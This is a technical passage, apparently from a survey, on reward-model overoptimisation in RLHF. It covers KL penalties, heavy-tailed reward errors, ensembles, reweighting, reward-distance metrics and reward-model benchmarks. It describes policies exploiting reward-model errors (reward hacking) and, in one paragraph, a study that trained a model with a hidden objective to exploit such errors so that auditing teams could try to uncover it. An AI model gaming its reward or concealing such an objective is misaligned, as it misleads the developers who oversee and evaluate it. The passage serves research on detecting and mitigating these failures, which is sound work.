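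In the example with answer lengths, θ° adds 2 points per 100 words. If the policy writes 250 to 350 words, raters prefer the shorter answers, and the best straight line subtracts 2 points per 100 words. With a straight-line reward model, more comparisons of short answers cannot reveal this change. If the model could represent a curve, enough comparisons of varied short answers would determine the curve's shape and predict the downturn. The argument therefore needs both misspecification and distribution shift. It does not establish how large the loss is, which depends on how badly the reward model's form fits people's preferences and how far the policy moves.

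### What a KL penalty can and cannot do

The KL penalty is the standard defence against overoptimisation, but Gao and colleagues found that it did not change the gold score of policies at a given distance from the initial policy. It raised only their proxy score, so its effect on true quality was like that of stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings, and they ran most of their reinforcement learning without the penalty.

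Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that the chance of an error greater than t is 1/t². Under the starting policy, an error above 10,000 points then occurs once in 100 million responses. A new policy could produce such errors once in 1,000 responses and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by at least 10 points, while the KL divergence would be about

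$$0.001\times\log\frac{0.001}{0.00000001}\;\approx\;0.01$$

At InstructGPT's penalty weight of 0.02, the penalty for this is 0.0002 points. The policy receives a very high reward, but users notice almost no difference because 999 of every 1,000 responses are as good or bad as before. If the errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 10 points would require a KL divergence of 50.

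Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty lets the policy's quality rise without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. They accept that independence probably fails in practice. It fails in the example with answer lengths, where the score is most inflated for the worst answers.

They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. Using the best string in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. It would also have produced a KL divergence of more than 13, because the chat model was so unlikely to write that string. These reward models therefore gave a policy little opportunity to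 exploit heavy tails. However, the team measured the scores rather than the errors, and the models are small and old by current standards.

A light-tailed error can still do damage, as Gans shows with an example in which rewards never exceed 1. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends both limiting how far the policy moves and changing the reward itself, because weaker optimisation does not repair an unreliable reward.

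### Scoring with several reward models

A developer can fit several reward models to the same comparisons from different random starting points and distrust responses on which they disagree. Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and another 0, 1 and 5. Both responses average 2.0, but using the lowest score gives the first 1.9 and the second 0. The developer can instead subtract a penalty for the variance of the scores from their average.

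*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested both rules with a gold reward model. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, neither rule led to overoptimisation, but scoring by the plain average did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, both rules reduced overoptimisation but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

Three separate reward models take up three times the memory of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses less memory by training one network with three final layers that each output a score. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the shared network reached gold scores similar to those of three separate networks.

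An ensemble can only detect errors on which its members differ. In the answer-length example, every straight line that fits the comparisons adds 2 points per 100 words, so all the members would give a 400-word answer a very high score. Disagreement reveals a shortage of data more reliably than it reveals a misspecification that all the members share.

### Fresh labels

Collecting new comparisons between the current policy's responses addresses distribution shift directly. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is b d log k higher than in a single round. With the invented constants from earlier, splitting the run up to its peak into three rounds would raise the gold score from 0.90 to 1.88. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that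 the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail if the rounds become too short.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation shrank each round as the reward models came closer to the gold one, but the gains began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, although it limited how far the policy could be optimised.

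Fresh labels also do not fix misspecification. If the developer in the length example pools equal numbers of comparisons from short and long answers, the upward and downward slopes cancel, and the best straight line is flat. Using only the newest comparisons gives the right slope for the current policy, but that slope becomes wrong once the policy moves far enough.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes updating the reward model during training by giving it access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In one case, a reward model had come to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The hidden states of overoptimised responses differed clearly from those of normal ones, which suggests a way to detect the problem, although the illustration compares only eight of each.

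### Reweighting the old labels

Ackermann and colleagues try to correct the reward model without buying new labels. Their method gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble what the policy now writes. For a preferred response yʷ and a rejected response yˡ, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi(y^{w}\mid x)\;\pi(y^{l}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{w}\mid x)\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{l}\mid x)}$$

where π is the current policy and π_ref is the starting policy that wrote the responses. If both responses have become ten times as probable, their comparison counts 100 times as much. With unlimited data, refitting with these weights leads to θ*, the best parameters for the current policy.

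To save compute, the team refits the reward model only once every 100,000 training samples. They also move the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy, reasoning that the new reward model is accurate there.

On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, two corrections raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% for ordinary PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. An 8-billion-parameter gold reward model judged the summaries. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgements, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three percentage points.

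| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value model reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, reward model corrected once | 68.6% |
| Full method, reward model corrected twice | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference without changing the reward model accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Correcting the reward model may add the other 4.2, but results in the main experiment varied by two to three points between runs, so a single run is weak evidence. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped, but less than the full method.

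The weights were also far milder in practice than in the theory. Extreme weights make the fit unstable, so the team raised each one to the power of 0.001. A comparison with a theoretical weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰, effectively zero, still counted at about 90% of full weight. Settings with somewhat stronger weights gave similar win rates.

Reweighting can only use comparisons already in the dataset. If every answer in the dataset is between 50 and 150 words long, there are no 300-word answers to weight more heavily. This is true even though the starting policy could in theory have written one, since a language model gives every possible response some probability. The method also requires the probability that the starting policy gave to each response, which a developer usually doesn't have for comparisons gathered from many public sources.

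## How can a learned reward be checked without a true reward?

A developer who had the true reward could measure a reward model's errors directly, but wouldn't need a reward model, because the policy could train on the true reward. The gold-reward-model experiments could measure these errors only because they used another reward model in place of the true reward. For a real assistant, developers have to rely on indirect checks, usually starting with the reward model's ranking accuracy on held-out comparisons.

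### What held-out comparisons can show

Suppose that one response in every pair is better and that raters pick it 75% of the time, with their mistakes falling at random. A reward model that ranks a share a of the pairs correctly then agrees with this share of the labels:

$$0.75a+0.25(1-a)=0.25+0.5a$$

If 25% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model scores 75%, and one that is right on 90% of pairs scores 70%. The label noise halves the difference between them from ten percentage points to five. With 1,000 test pairs, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the test would probably miss a real difference of two points, which would appear as only one.

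A perfect reward model would match raters' choices more often than raters match each other's. InstructGPT's reward models predicted held-out contractors' choices 69.6% of the time, close to the 72.6% rate at which contractors agreed with one another. If the contractors' errors were independent, that agreement rate implies that each contractor was right about 84% of the time. A perfect reward model would then have matched their choices about 84% of the time, and the actual models would have been right on about 79% of pairs.

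Mistakes that raters share are a bigger problem. Suppose that raters always pick the worse response in 15 of 100 pairs because it sounds more confident, and that they slip at random in 10 of the other 85. A perfect reward model would agree with the raters on 75% of the pairs. A worse reward model, which scores the confident response higher in those 15 pairs and is right on the other 85, would agree with them on 90%.

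An unusually high score can therefore be a warning. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five raters for each pair. On average, 74.1% of them sided with the majority. The paper calls any accuracy above 78% on this data suspect, most likely because test labels leaked into training or the labels don't measure what they should. The 74.1% figure counts each rater's own vote as part of the majority, so it overstates how well one person predicts the other four. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) applies a similar rule to emotion labels. If a classifier beats the estimated ceiling by more than the margin of error, the paper attributes the result to a problem with the ceiling, leaked labels or a mismatched procedure, and does not allow a claim of superhuman performance.

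Accuracy also counts every pair equally, although raters make most of their random mistakes on close pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, which Sun and Shen used to simulate raters, a label is correct 55% of the time when the true rewards differ by 0.2 and 95% of the time when they differ by 3. A reward model that confuses nearly equal responses can have the same accuracy as one that occasionally ranks a terrible response above a good one. *TASTE* recommends reporting accuracy separately for pairs on which raters agreed and pairs on which they disagreed.

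Distribution shift also limits the test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy may be misleading if the test responses differ from those the current policy writes.

### Why comparisons don't determine one reward

Suppose a reward model gives three responses to a prompt scores of 1, 2 and 3. Adding 10 to all three changes neither the predicted choices nor the trained policy. In the formula for the optimal policy, the extra 10 multiplies every response's weight by e^(10/β), and this factor cancels when the weights are divided by their total. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves both results for any constant that depends only on the prompt. Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable, so a developer can't conclude that a response scoring 5 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another.

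Rescaling is different. Multiplying the original scores by 3 and adding 8 gives 11, 14 and 17. The table assumes that the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability and that the KL penalty's weight, β, is 1.

| | Scores 1, 2, 3 | Scores 11, 14, 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of raters who prefer the second response to the first | 73% | 95% |
| Response that best-of-n sampling picks from the three | third | third |
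| Probability of the third response after policy training | 67% | 95% |

If people choose exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, enough labels can distinguish these two rewards, because one predicts a rate of 73% and the other 95%. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that such noisy comparisons reveal the size of reward differences, while error-free comparisons reveal little beyond the order of the rewards. Raters who never made mistakes would make the same choices whether the true scores were 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 100. The result for noisy comparisons depends on the precise form of the noise, which real raters are unlikely to match exactly.

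Ranking accuracy cannot detect an error of scale. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that randomly flipping training labels had little effect on a reward model's accuracy up to a point. But flipping changes the preference rates that the model learns. If 90% of raters prefer one response and 30% of the labels are flipped, the recorded share falls to 66%, and the best-fitting score gap shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.66. The order stays the same, but for this pair the smaller gap affects the policy as if the weight of the KL penalty had more than tripled.

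### Measuring the distance between two rewards

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance between reward functions called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It avoids two problems with subtracting one set of scores from another. Subtraction makes the scores 1, 2, 3 and 11, 14, 17 look very different, although they rank the responses identically. It also makes two opposite rewards look almost the same if both are close to zero.

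For responses to a single prompt, EPIC first subtracts the average score, which turns 1, 2, 3 into −1, 0, 1 and turns 11, 14, 17 into −3, 0, 3. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two sets and converts it into a distance between 0 and 1:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

| Scores compared with 1, 2, 3 | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 14, 17 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 0.91 | 0.21 |
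| 1, 3, 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 1 |

The second row has perfect ranking accuracy but an EPIC distance above zero, because that distance also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps.

Tasks with several steps allow another harmless difference, potential shaping. A designer could pay a robot a point for each step towards its goal and deduct a point for each step back. Without discounting, these payments add up to an amount that depends only on where the robot starts and finishes, so they don't change which policy is best. Formally, shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, where Φ can be any function of the situation and γ is the discount on future rewards. To remove it, EPIC replaces each reward with

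$$R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here a is the action that led from s to s′. The average runs over situations S and S′ and actions A, drawn independently. When nothing follows a response, γ is effectively zero, and the formula subtracts the average score for the prompt.

Independent draws can produce impossible moves, such as a jump across a room. A learned reward may be very wrong about these moves because its training data never included them. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) therefore introduced the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which draws the next situation only from those the action could produce. In the three-response example, DARD gives the same results as EPIC.

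In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) proposed a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison. These distances remove shaping and ignore how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. They then remove scale by dividing each adjusted reward by its overall size. In the example, −1, 0, 1 and −3, 0, 3 both become about −0.71, 0, 0.71, so their distance is zero.

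Two rewards with a STARC distance of zero rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small distance guarantees low worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. They also prove that a large distance guarantees that some policy choice has high regret. EPIC does not guarantee low worst-case regret in this form. They also compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC.

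STARC distances are less reliable when estimated from samples. In a simulated robot arm task, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimate for a reward and its opposite was 1.71, so the two pairs were still in the right order. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of samples that contain only a few of the possible moves.

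All three distances ignore the scale of the rewards, which matters in RLHF. They treat rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 11, 14, 17 as equivalent, but with the same KL penalty, the first set produces a policy that chooses the best response 67% of the time, and the second produces one that chooses it 95% of the time.

The larger obstacle is that each of these distances needs a second reward for comparison. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing reward models built with different methods or data, reasoning that a large cluster of similar models is more likely to be right. But reward models trained on labels from the same raters could also cluster because they share those raters' biases.

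The comparison also depends on which situations it covers. To test this, Gleave and colleagues built a deliberately faulty reward called Mirage for a maze task. It matched the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than the real goal.

| Reward | EPIC distance from the truth, random moves | EPIC distance, random and expert moves mixed | True return of a policy trained on it |
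|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

On random moves, the Mirage reward appeared closer to the true reward than a learned reward that trained good policies did, because those moves rarely reached the spot where Mirage was wrong. The flaw was clear only when the sample combined random and expert moves.

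### A stronger judge or a known answer

Developers often use a stronger model's judgements in place of the true reward. EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality, so if a reward model is within 0.1 of the judge, and the judge is within 0.3 of the truth, the reward model is within 0.4 of the truth. But nobody can measure the 0.3 without a true reward. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) avoids choosing one judge by treating each of ten reward models as the true reward for the other nine. This allows controlled experiments, but none of the ten is the human standard.

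Tasks with known answers provide a standard independent of the reward model. A program can check whether a sum is right or whether code passes its tests, and the developer can then see whether the reward model prefers correct solutions. But these tests cover only what a program can check, and a reward model that does well on them may do worse elsewhere. *DualEval* (2026) measured, for different kinds of prompt, how often two reward models chose the response that people preferred, excluding ties.

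| Type of prompt | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

A developer who tested the proprietary reward model only on mathematics would greatly overestimate how often it matches people on other prompts. Some of the gap may come from the labels, since people probably agree more about mathematics than about general chat. The samples are also small, with standard errors of about three percentage points for this model on mathematics and coding.

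### Training a fresh policy on the finished reward

When a policy and reward model learn together, the policy can do well even if the final reward is poor. The reward only has to push the policy in a useful direction at each stage, and the policy keeps what it learned earlier. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by freezing the final reward and training a new policy on it from scratch.

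They used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with artificial comparisons generated from its known reward. They varied how much the original policy trained between rounds of labelling. For each amount, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five fresh policies on each finished reward. More training improved the original policy but made the fresh ones worse, although the number of comparisons stayed the same. At the largest amount, most comparisons showed the robot already running well. The team suspects that the reward model learned too little about how to get from bad running to good.

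In a simpler task, the policy earned reward for staying in one of two rooms. The original policies rarely visited the other room, so the reward model had little data there and could score parts of it too high. Some fresh policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with true rewards near zero. With an average of five reward models, every fresh policy did at least as well as its original. The original policies performed about the same with or without averaging, so testing only them would have missed the problem.

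Gleave and colleagues found a similar gap in their maze with two versions of a method that learns rewards from demonstrations. The policies trained alongside the rewards had true returns of −5.4 and −5.1, about as good as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the finished rewards had true returns of −27.3 and −30.7.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) had more success after using human feedback to repair faulty rewards. New policies trained on the repaired rewards were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the policies used during the repair, so a reward that passes a short retraining test can still fail a longer one.

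All these experiments used a known true reward to score the fresh policy. Without one, a developer must ask people or a judge which policy is better, and two policies that exploit the same flaw can both look good. Retraining is also more informative for online methods, which update the policy and reward model together, than for the standard three-stage pipeline, where the policy already trains on a finished reward model. Even with online methods, a fresh language model would normally start from the same pretrained network, so it would explore less varied behaviour than a randomly initialised policy.

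### Inspecting the network and planting flaws

A developer can also examine what the reward model responds to. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell did this with saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an input affects the output. They then tested their interpretations with handmade inputs.

In one small world, an agent earned 1 point for reaching a goal block in one of two corners. Researchers trained a reward model on the true rewards, which should be easier than learning from human choices. A saliency map suggested that the model ignored where the goal had been before each move. The agent covers the goal on reaching it, so the researchers guessed that the model had learned to give a point whenever no goal was visible. The model's output was close to 1 when they deleted the goal from an image, and close to 0 when they added a second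 goal, even though the agent had just reached the first.

Policies trained on this faulty reward still did almost as well as those trained on the true one, even in a new world with two goals. The flaw would matter if the agent could reach an object that removed the goals, since the reward model would reward it for doing so. Inspecting the learned reward revealed the wrong rule, but researchers couldn't predict from this whether a policy trained on it would perform worse.

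The team also found that their reward model for the submarine game Seaquest responded most to the score display. It could predict reward from changes in the digits alone, so a test with a known reward can reveal that reward in the model's input. Without the display, the model's output became much noisier, but a policy trained on that output performed somewhat comparably to one trained on the true reward.

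*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) extends the use of altered inputs to whole sequences of actions. For language models, researchers can run similar checks by rewording text or scoring every token in a vocabulary. These checks can find flaws that researchers think to look for, but a language model has far more possible inputs than a small grid.

Researchers can test inspection methods by planting a known flaw in a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors that its training documents attributed to reward models. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, without telling them about this objective. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data. The training documents described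 the errors explicitly, so searching them could lead a team to the answer, which may not be possible with a flaw that arises by accident. The teams were also auditing a policy, and it could be harder to find a flaw in a reward model before any policy has exploited it.

### When every check shares the same bias

Human evaluation of the final policy tests the result that matters most to users, but it cannot show where a problem came from. A policy can be bad because the reinforcement learning failed, even if the reward model is good. Human evaluation can also miss a bad reward model, since one can still produce a good policy. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy correctly chooses A until A becomes unavailable, and then chooses C, the worst outcome.

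The people who judge the final policy may also share the biases of those who labelled the training data. Casper and colleagues point out that failures in training and evaluation will then be correlated. Suppose an old policy answers 80% of questions correctly in cautious language, and a new one answers 70% correctly but always sounds confident. Judges can check the answers to 40% of the questions. On these they choose the correct answer, or pick at random if both are right or both are wrong. On the other 60% they choose the confident answer, so the new policy wins most comparisons even though it is less accurate.

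If the two policies' errors are independent, the new policy wins 45% of the comparisons that judges can check and all of the others, for an overall win rate of 78%. Hiring more judges of the same kind would only make that figure more precise. A reward model fitted to their choices would learn to score confident answers higher, and would accurately predict held-out comparisons from the same people. A stronger judge trained on their labels would probably agree with the reward model.

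Using different people to train and test a model removes only part of this problem. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* splits each item's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the classifier. This prevents one person's random mistakes from affecting both the ceiling and the score, but any bias the groups share remains. In the example, the judges would need a way to check the answers. If they could check the answers to every question, the new policy's win rate would fall from 78% to 45%, and they would prefer the old policy.

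## Does a better test score mean a better trained model?

Training a policy with every candidate reward model and asking people to judge the results is expensive. Most developers therefore compare the reward models on a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with responses of known quality, and expect the model with the higher score to produce the better policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces.

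### What the benchmarks contain

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs in which one response is better for a reason that can be checked, such as a bug in the other response's code, to avoid the ceiling that disagreement between raters puts on scores in older test sets. The benchmark has 2,985 prompts covering chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. A reward model passes a prompt if it scores the better response higher, so guessing gets 50%. Of the more than 80 models tested, ArmoRM had the highest overall score, 89.0, and got 97.3% on reasoning.

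Some of those reasoning pairs, the mathematics ones, were easy because they contained the formatting clue that Wu and colleagues found. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 responses to each prompt from the same language model, so right and wrong answers had much the same style. On pairs from this set, ArmoRM picked the correct answer 71% of the time in mathematics and 54% in coding, although the problems may also have been harder.

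The benchmark by Frick and colleagues, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 2,555 prompts of this kind. It also includes 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on responses from two anonymous language models.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder again. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The team also checked that no prompt overlapped with any of 20 common tests of language models, because otherwise a reward model could look good just because it had seen the questions used to judge the policy. The last column of the table gives the results of the highest-scoring reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 by Liu and colleagues.

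| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right | Top reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | it contains no factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | it obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | the solution is correct | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | it helps or refuses as a written standard requires | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | it answers the actual prompt, not a slightly altered one | 98.4 |
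| Ties | 102 | it is one of several correct answers | 81.2 |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. A reward model that is right on 90% of individual pairs would get about 73% of these prompts right if its errors were independent. This helps explain why leading models score at least 20 points lower here than on the original RewardBench.

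Ties contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. If "red" gets 5, "green" 4 and "brown" 2, the reward model does well. If "red" gets 9 instead, the order is still right, but a policy would learn to say "red" every time.

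### Picking responses and training policies

Malik and colleagues first used best-of-n sampling to test whether these scores predict anything useful. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, trained with supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests. These covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then scored the responses, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt was selected.

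The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87, so the score accounted for about three quarters of the variation in quality. The 113 reward models ranged from weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get than among good ones only. Scores in the mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well.

The results were different for policy training. The team trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but among those that suited the policy, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies of about the same quality. These policies scored close to the 60.3 achieved by a version trained with DPO on the same preference data, and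 the best one scored higher.

This plateau may partly come from how the team measured success. For each reward model, they reported the best checkpoint across runs with several training settings, so a policy that improved and later collapsed would still get a good result.

Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy. These reward models were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Both descend from the same Llama base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the problem. Results also fell when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the policy's. Weakening the KL penalty did not eliminate the problem. Scores on other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well and PPO results badly. The experiment shows that a reward model's lineage can matter, but it used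 one starting policy and only reward models with the same tokenizer, so it can't establish how much lineage matters in other setups.

Wen and colleagues found a smaller difference between best-of-n sampling and PPO. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each, and treated each one in turn as the true reward. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to policies of quite different quality.

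They also found that the most useful test pairs depend on how the developer will use the reward model. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response best predicted results. For PPO, accuracy on pairs of a good and a middling response was a better predictor, probably because PPO moves the policy further and its later responses are mostly good. Testing on responses from the policy itself did not consistently help. Using more responses per prompt helped when the total number of responses was fixed. With a fixed number of noisy human comparisons, it helped only for best-of-n sampling.

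Even for best-of-n sampling, a general benchmark may predict less well in a specialised field. *PRMB* (2026) tested reward models on long counselling conversations and measured how closely the chosen responses resembled those of real counsellors. Rankings on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.63 with these results, compared with 0.70 for a benchmark made for counselling. The reported p-values imply that only about nine reward models were compared, which is too few to show that the specialised benchmark predicts better.

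### A reward model that ranks perfectly but teaches slowly

Accuracy counts only which response gets the higher score, but policy training also uses the size of the gap. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each response, and training changes that number at a rate of

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)$$

Here r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's responses to prompt x. Responses that score above the average become more likely, and the probabilities of common responses change faster than those of rare ones. If all the likely responses get almost the same score, the policy hardly changes.

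Suppose a policy gives three responses with equal probability, and their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the three responses | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 | 1.0, 0, 0.2 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Variance of the scores | 0.0003 | 0.19 |
| Initial rise in true reward | 0.002 | 0.044 |

Reward model A makes no mistakes, but true reward initially rises 20 times as fast with reward model B. B puts the second and third responses in the wrong order, but this does little harm because B scores the best response far above both.

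*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by a team at Princeton University, defines reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own responses. It proves that when this variance is low, both the proxy reward and the true reward rise slowly, however accurate the reward model is. Because the variance depends on which responses the policy tends to write, the same reward model can train one policy well and another poorly.

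In their main experiment, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. A sixth reward model used the true scores with the gaps between them reduced, which kept every pair in the right order. The table includes three of the five mixtures.

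| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy improved more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, true reward rose faster with one learned reward model than with the true scores. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner with learned reward models than with the true scores, and it could fall because of overoptimisation.

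After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with the average of reward variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from only six reward models, and the squeezed one, which the team built to be accurate and slow, probably accounts for much of the negative correlation.

Rescaling the scores does not seem to fix small gaps. The team had already put all the reward models on a common scale, and their variances still differed. Multiplying all rewards by a constant didn't change the trends in preliminary tests either. The team points out that when the useful signal is weak, noise can dominate the estimated update, and multiplying the rewards amplifies that noise too.

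GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and usually divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. In the three-response example, this normalisation turns reward model A's scores into 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and reward model B's into 1.39, −0.93 and −0.46. True reward then rises about a third faster with A than with B, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

However, real reward models make errors. When the gaps between scores are tiny, much of each gap may be error, and the division enlarges that too. The paper reports that its conclusions extend to GRPO, but its GRPO runs compare public reward models across different policies and do not include the test with squeezed scores. Under this kind of normalisation, the evidence that the best reward model depends on the policy is therefore stronger than the evidence that a perfect ranker trains a policy slowly.

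In that comparison, the team used four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. Which one produced the largest gain in true reward depended on the policy. The reward model with the lowest score had the highest reward variance, and policies trained with it gained the most reward by its own scoring, but they did not gain the most true reward because its accuracy was low.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

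Ranking accuracy also counts every wrong ranking as equally bad. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of an error depends on which responses the policy already tends to write.

Surprisingly, an error can help. In the paper's example, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and all others have −1. Suppose the policy starts with the probabilities in the table, and training changes each response's number at the rate given by the formula above.

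| Response | Starting probability | Change with the true rewards | Change if the mediocre response scores −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1% | +0.016 | +0.020 |
| Mediocre | 19% | +0.273 | −0.004 |
| All others | 80% | −0.290 | −0.016 |

With the true rewards, the mediocre response gains 17 times as fast as the best one because it is much more common. Soon the policy produces it almost every time, which brings the average reward close to 0.8. Training then almost stops, because the best response is only 0.2 above the average and hardly ever appears. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, only the best response gains.

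Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by the mediocre response can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes that what the policy learns about one response doesn't carry over to another. If the best and mediocre responses are similar, learning can carry over and the delay may not occur. If the policy represents them as opposites, it may never reach the best one.

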